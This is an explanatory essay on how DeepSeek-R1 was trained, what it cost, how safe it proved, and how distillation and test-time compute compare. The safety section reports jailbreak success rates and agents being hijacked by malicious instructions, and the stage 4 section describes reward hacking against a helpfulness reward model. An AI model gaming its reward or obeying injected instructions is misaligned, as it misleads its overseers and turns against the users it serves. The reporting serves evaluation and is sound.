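Schmid writes that language mixing "was solved for R1". This is a mistake, because both the first version of the paper, from January 2025, and the revised one list language mixing among R1's limitations. DeepSeek optimised R1 for Chinese and English, and the model could still reason, or even answer, in English when asked a question in another language.

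### Stage 3: rejection sampling and a second round of fine-tuning

The third stage was meant to turn a specialist into a general assistant. DeepSeek gave the stage 2 model a large set of reasoning questions, sampled several answers to each and kept only the correct ones. This is rejection sampling. It also removed reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. To these roughly 600,000 examples DeepSeek added about 200,000 of other kinds, such as writing, translation and factual questions. The exact total was 804,745:

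| Domain | Examples | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Programming | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science and technology | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |

Schmid gets the two round numbers right but describes the dataset as "focusing on writing, role-playing, and other general-purpose tasks". Those tasks were new at this stage, but three quarters of the examples were mathematics and programming.

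The Bite also reads as if DeepSeek-V3 had judged all 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek marked answers with fixed rules where it could and used V3 only for some of the rest, giving it the reference answer to compare with. This matters to anyone copying the method, because a language model can compare an answer with a known solution much more easily than it can decide unaided whether the answer is right.

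Many of the 200,000 other examples came from the data DeepSeek had used to fine-tune DeepSeek-V3. For some tasks, DeepSeek prompted V3 to write out its thinking before it answered, in short conversational paragraphs that began with what the user needed. Simple messages such as "hello" got no reasoning. R1's thinking about a poem or an email thus began as an imitation of text that V3 had written and people had checked for accuracy.

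Fine-tuning the base model on all this raised IF-Eval from 72.0% to 78.1% and AlpacaEval from 55.8% to 62.1%. Aider-Polyglot, a test of editing existing code, rose from 25.6% to 44.8%, which DeepSeek attributes partly to the software engineering examples. AIME rose from 74.0% to 78.1%, so the new model did slightly better than the one whose answers it was trained on. The difference is little more than one problem out of 30, but restarting from the base model did not hurt performance in mathematics. Discarding wrong answers may explain the gain.

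Rejection sampling, like the accuracy reward, accepts right answers with faulty reasoning, and fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate that reasoning. Nearly all the examples were also single exchanges, which DeepSeek warns may have limited R1 in longer conversations.

### Stage 4: reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness

The last stage extends reinforcement learning to requests that fixed rules can't score. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, human preferences are imperfect for this kind of training because they are subjective. DeepSeek kept its rules for reasoning questions and trained two reward models for everything else, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

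To train the helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek needed to know which of two answers was better. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* includes a prompt for a language model to write its own answer first and then compare the two candidates with it. R1's helpfulness rewards therefore came from a model trained on an AI judge's preferences. Raschka, writing in February 2025, had assumed that people supplied these preferences.

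Schmid's summary, "a combination of Rule-Based and Outcome Reward Models", is accurate but leaves out the proportions. The stage lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek added the general requests and preference rewards only for the last 400. It had found that longer training against a reward model could lead to reward hacking. In its published example, the helpfulness reward keeps rising while the model's performance on Codeforces falls. DeepSeek responded by stopping early, and it describes reinforcement learning without reliable rewards as an open problem.

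AlpacaEval rose by 25.5 points in this stage, compared with about 6 in each of the previous two. Some of the increase may reflect agreement between AI judges, because one shaped the reward and another scored the test. People seem to have liked the answers too. On 24 January 2025, R1 tied for first place with OpenAI's o1 and a Google model in the style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors choose between two anonymous answers.

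DeepSeek calls the gains in mathematics and code marginal. That is fair for AIME, which rose by 1.7 points, but the Codeforces rating rose by 283, more than in stages 2 and 3 combined. The most likely cause is the 1,300 training steps before DeepSeek added the reward models.

R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on some tests, including a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%) and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%). Making the model pleasant to use may have reduced its reasoning ability somewhat, but DeepSeek did not run the experiment that would settle this.

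### What the training cost

According to DeepSeek, the whole procedure took 147,000 GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one chip running for an hour. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 hours, creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000, and training R1 took 41,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, the total cost is $294,000.

The full price of R1 was much higher. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the base model cost about another $6 million, so the steps Schmid describes account for around 5% of the combined sum. Salaries and DeepSeek's preparatory experiments with a smaller model on a different type of chip are not included either. Someone who already has a good base model could afford the method, which helps explain why so many groups tried it in 2025.

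### How safe R1 was

"Harmlessness" appears only once in the Bite, in the description of stage 4. Schmid had little more information to work from in January. DeepSeek added its detailed safety results later that year, and Scientific American reports that peer reviewers' comments prompted DeepSeek to say more about safety.

For its in-house test, DeepSeek wrote 1,120 questions in Chinese and English on subjects such as discrimination, crime and self-harm, and had GPT-4o classify the answers. R1 gave an unsafe answer to 25.2% of them. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but ordinary chat training, did so for 17.6%. The rate was 9.0% for OpenAI's o1 and 10.7% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

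In DeepSeek's own service, an external filter lowers R1's rate to 8.5% but raises refusals from 5.6% to 27.3%. The filter checks the user's message for risky keywords and sends suspicious exchanges to DeepSeek-V3, which decides whether to withdraw the answer. The filter is not part of the weights, so anyone who runs a downloaded copy has to build their own, which DeepSeek recommends doing.

R1 did much worse against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. When DeepSeek combined its test questions with jailbreak instructions, the share of unsafe answers from R1 without the filter rose to 85.9%, compared with 36.4% for DeepSeek-V3 and 30.4% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek calls R1's inherent safety moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's, which is roughly right for plain questions (GPT-4o gave 22.0% unsafe answers) but clearly wrong for jailbreaks. With the filter, R1's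 unsafe share on jailbreaks fell to 4.3%, mainly because the service refused 87.3% of the requests.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has independently tested DeepSeek's models. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, covers R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528 and the later V3.1. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the three, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI also tested the models as agents, programs that carry out tasks such as handling email. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

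The announcement is openly partisan, and in it the US commerce secretary declares that "American AI dominates". There are still good reasons to believe the jailbreak result. DeepSeek's own figure of 85.9% is nearly as bad, and TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the downloaded weights, which come without the filter. Open weights can't explain the whole gap, since OpenAI's gpt-oss, one of the American models, is also free to download.

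CAISI later found that GLM-5.2, a newer model, was potentially more robust against jailbreaks and hijacking than the other Chinese open models it had evaluated. CAISI added that people who run an open model themselves can bypass its safeguards even if it resists jailbreaks well.

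## Smaller models and longer thinking: distillation and test-time compute

DeepSeek also used the roughly 800,000 examples from stage 3 to train the six distilled models. The Bite leaves out these models, so Schmid's opinion of them is unknown. A January 2025 blog post by an early user, also titled *DeepSeek-R1*, mentions that Schmid was dispelling myths about DeepSeek by the 27th, but no copy of what Schmid wrote has been found.

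### The six distilled models

DeepSeek's distillation was plain supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek took an existing open model, such as Qwen2.5-32B, and trained it to reproduce the examples in two or three passes, 64 examples at a time, for a total of 25,000 to 38,000 updates. The small model receives only finished text from the large one, so the two can have completely different designs. A developer who ran "R1" on a laptop was therefore running a Qwen or Llama model trained to write like R1.

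DeepSeek did no reinforcement learning on these models. It expected that this could improve them substantially, but left the work to others. The scores in *DeepSeek-R1*, all in per cent, were impressive in early 2025:

| Model | AIME 2024, single attempt | AIME 2024, vote of 64 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (for comparison) | 9.3 | 13.4 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
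| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 52.7 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 83.3 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 50.4 | 80.0 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 80.0 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distilled Llama 70B | 70.0 | 86.7 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 86.7 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The smallest model easily beat GPT-4o in mathematics but clearly lost in science and programming. Its 33.8% on GPQA is not far above the 25% expected from guessing, since each question has four options. The starting model matters as well as the size. The 7B Qwen did better on AIME than the 8B Llama, probably because DeepSeek had started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was already specialised in mathematics.

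People who tried the small models were often disappointed. The same early user's blog post quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who called the experience "kind of depressing" because the reasoning was there but the model wasn't smart enough to use it. The largest one also scored lower in outside testing than DeepSeek had reported. The research group Epoch AI's page *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B* lists 56% on GPQA Diamond, compared with DeepSeek's 65.2%. The best score on Epoch AI's list is now 96%, so these models are mainly interesting for how DeepSeek made them.

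### Distil, or run reinforcement learning on the small model?

A developer could also train a small model directly with R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, without a teacher. DeepSeek tried this with Qwen2.5-32B, using mathematics, programming and science questions for more than 10,000 steps. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, while the same base model scored 72.6% and 57.2% after distillation. The AIME gap is nearly 8 problems out of 30, too large to put down to luck. Reinforcement learning also took more work, because the model had to make 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, or over 5 million answers in total.

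So distillation looks like the better choice for someone with access to a strong teacher. The comparison doesn't show that distillation is cheaper overall, because it leaves out the cost of making the teacher. It also doesn't show how to surpass the best existing model. DeepSeek concluded that going further may still take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

It was also one run with one recipe, and other companies did not get the same gap. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares each company's average scores on four benchmarks. DeepSeek got 71.55 with distillation and 58.45 with reinforcement learning, while the French company Mistral, which tried both on a 24-billion-parameter model, got 60.71 and 58.91. The teachers, students and benchmarks all differed, so it's hard to say which difference explains why the gap was about 13 points for DeepSeek and about 2 for Mistral.

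In mid-2025 the advantage of distillation for small models still looked fairly settled. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes it as cheaper and notably more effective than reinforcement learning. But *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the two methods using the same questions and prompts for each base model, and only Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which DeepSeek had used for its distilled 7B, improved more with distillation. Distillation got only one pass over the data in these experiments, while DeepSeek made two or three passes over 800,000 examples, which may explain much of the disagreement. The better method probably depends on how much teacher-written text is available, so a developer with only a modest set of questions shouldn't assume that DeepSeek's result carries over.

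Fine-tuning on a small amount of well-chosen text can still improve a model substantially. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on just 1,000 problems with reasoning written by a Google Gemini model. This took 7 GPU hours and raised the AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 50.0%, slightly above the score from DeepSeek's long reinforcement learning run, though s1 started from a chat-tuned model. The choice of problems mattered a lot. Training on a random 1,000 from the same pool gave only 36.7%, while training on all 59,000 gave 53.3% and took 394 GPU hours.

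A teacher can also help on problems where the small model's attempts all fail and GRPO has nothing to reinforce, because the teacher's solutions show steps that the small model would never have written. According to the literature summary in *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026), the base model seems to limit what reinforcement learning can achieve, while distillation can bring in new reasoning. As the previous sections showed, researchers still dispute whether the base model sets this limit.

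Developers often distill a model first and then apply reinforcement learning, as in the *G1* experiments on graph problems. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus similarly adds reinforcement learning to a model fine-tuned on selected reasoning examples. R1 is arguably a third example, since its first fine-tuning used answers from R1-Zero.

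### One long chain or many votes

Schmid mentions test-time compute only in the remark about R1-Zero's "more thinking time" and in a line about methods that DeepSeek did without. Writing a longer chain of thought is only one way to use more computation on a question. A developer can also have the model answer many times and take the most common answer, or use a scoring model to choose which unfinished solutions to continue. Hariri and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't treat these methods as interchangeable amounts of "budget", because they use different resources and fail in different ways.

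DeepSeek compared long chains of thought with voting on 366 problems from 2024 mathematics contests. R1 solved 61.8% of them, using an average of 8,793 thinking tokens per problem. GPT-4o solved 24.7%, with an average of 711 output tokens. Voting over 16 GPT-4o answers used about 11,400 tokens per problem, more than R1, but barely improved the score. On AIME 2024, voting over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

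Voting works only when the right answer is the model's most common answer. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time and its wrong answers are all different. With enough votes, the right answer will nearly always win. But if the model makes the same mistake 40% of the time, more votes make that mistake more certain to win. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that the samples are independent, so no attempt can build on or correct an earlier one.

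GPT-4o and R1 are very different models, and some of the gap between them has nothing to do with how they use tokens. The *s1* experiments offer a closer comparison, between Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and a version of it that Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned to reason at length. Even with voting over as many as 64 answers, the original model did not match the fine-tuned one.

Voting works much better once a model reasons well. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 with single attempts and 86.7% with a vote over 64 attempts. At least one of the 64 attempts was right on 27 of the 30 problems (90.0%), and the vote missed only one of those 27.

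The gain was larger still for the distilled 7B model, which went from 55.5% to 83.3%, above R1's score on single attempts. But generating 64 answers with a 7B model takes roughly 12 times as much computation as generating one with R1, if the answers are about equally long, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token. The developer does save memory, which may well be the scarcer resource.

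### Search guided by a scoring model

A month before R1 came out, Schmid's employer, Hugging Face, published *Scaling test-time compute with open models*, a detailed study of search. The study tested small Llama models on MATH-500 using a process reward model. The best-known method in it is beam search. The model writes, say, 16 versions of the first step, the process reward model scores them, and the program keeps the best 4. The model then writes 4 continuations of each, which makes 16 again, and this repeats until the solutions are complete.

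Majority voting stopped improving much after about 64 answers. Using the process reward model to choose among complete answers worked better, and beam search worked better still. Beam search with 16 solutions matched the result of choosing among 256 complete answers. It brought Llama 3.2 1B to nearly 55%, compared with 30.6% in Meta's own test without search, and the 1B model needed only 32 solutions to match the 8B model. When Hugging Face chose the search method based on the problem's difficulty, a 3B model beat the 70B one.

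These results somewhat overstate what the small models can do alone. The process reward model had 8 billion parameters, so most of the "1B" system's parameters were in the scorer. Beam search also did worse than simple voting on easy problems, especially with large compute budgets. If one early step got a high score, all the surviving solutions built on it, so the search lost variety. Hugging Face partly fixed this by splitting the search into separate trees, which helped when the budget was large.

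That work was still fresh in mind at Hugging Face, so it makes sense that Schmid listed it as a surprise that DeepSeek "didn't use" Monte Carlo tree search or process reward models. This is true of the finished R1 but misleading about its development, because DeepSeek tried both. The first version of its paper already had a section on unsuccessful attempts.

For process reward models, DeepSeek gives these reasons:

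- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is right. Automatic labels may be unreliable, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- The problems of any neural reward model, reward hacking and costly retraining, apply here too.

DeepSeek wanted tree search to improve its models in a cycle, as it had for AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go. A value model would guide the search to good answers, the language model and the value model would both train on them, and the next search would be better. But text has vastly more possible continuations than chess has moves, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could expand each branch, which could leave it stuck on a mediocre solution. DeepSeek also found it hard to train a value model good enough to guide every step and keep the cycle improving.

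This is consistent with the Llama results. Hugging Face used a fixed scorer to choose among solutions, while DeepSeek tried to use one throughout a long training run, where the model can learn to exploit the scorer's flaws over thousands of updates. DeepSeek accepts that process reward models are good at ranking answers and can help guide a search. It also says its failures don't rule out using these methods to produce good reasoning models.

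Microsoft researchers did get the training cycle to work in mathematics. For *rStar-Math*, presented at ICML 2025, they ran four rounds of tree search and retraining on 747,000 problems. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH benchmark from 58.8% to 90.0%, and brought it to an average of 53.3% on AIME, without learning from a stronger reasoning model. DeepSeek's distilled 7B, made from the same base model, got 92.8% on MATH-500 and 55.5% on AIME 2024. The test sets aren't identical, but the scores are close enough to suggest that search was a workable method for a small model, though it was much more complicated than distilling R1.

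### When longer thinking goes wrong

R1 reasons for longer on harder questions. It uses fewer than 100 tokens on 1 + 1, fewer than 7,000 on the simpler contest problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. But DeepSeek still saw R1 reason excessively about simple questions and sometimes get stuck in a wrong line of reasoning.

*s1* was an early test of whether forcing a model to keep thinking improves its answers. Muennighoff and colleagues blocked the marker that ends the model's reasoning and added the word "Wait" instead. In their example, the model first counts two r's in "raspberry", then rereads the word after the "Wait" and corrects its count to three. The method raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%.

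That is a gain of two problems out of 30. The gain levelled off after six extensions, and blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. Asking for more reasoning steps failed more badly. When the researchers requested as many as 512, the model reached its length limit on 12 of the 30 problems.

They also found that longer answers were wrong more often. They sampled answers to the same problems until every answer fell under a length limit, and accuracy dropped as they raised the limit. This doesn't show that length causes the errors. The researchers suspect that the model tends to give short answers when it is on the right track from the start, while long answers contain mistakes and attempts to repair them. If so, cutting a long answer short would save tokens without making it right.

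Work from 2026 mostly confirms the pattern. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy typically rises with the length of the reasoning, peaks and then falls. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracks how answers to individual problems change as the model thinks for longer, and finds that overthinking starts at around 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones. I don't expect those thresholds to hold for other models, but the difference between them is a good argument against setting the same token limit for every question.

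*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes merely wasteful overthinking, in which the model finds its answer early and keeps confirming it, from overthinking that turns a right answer into a wrong one. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes models writing out long reasoning for very simple arithmetic, which adds delay and cost but doesn't improve accuracy. Questions with no solution cause worse problems, because there is no answer at which to stop.

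The harm from longer thinking is also visible in the reasoning, when the model reaches the correct result and then abandons it. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes this failure and finds that forcing a model to keep thinking, as in *s1*, helps at first but then leads to repetition and lower accuracy.

A limit on thinking tokens reduces waste and stops loops. Muennighoff and colleagues found that making a looping model give its best guess slightly improved scores, and some newer open models, such as Qwen3, have built-in controls for this. But a limit does little for a model that has gone wrong early, because a single chain can recover only by revising itself. Starting several fresh attempts and taking a vote on the answer works better in that case.
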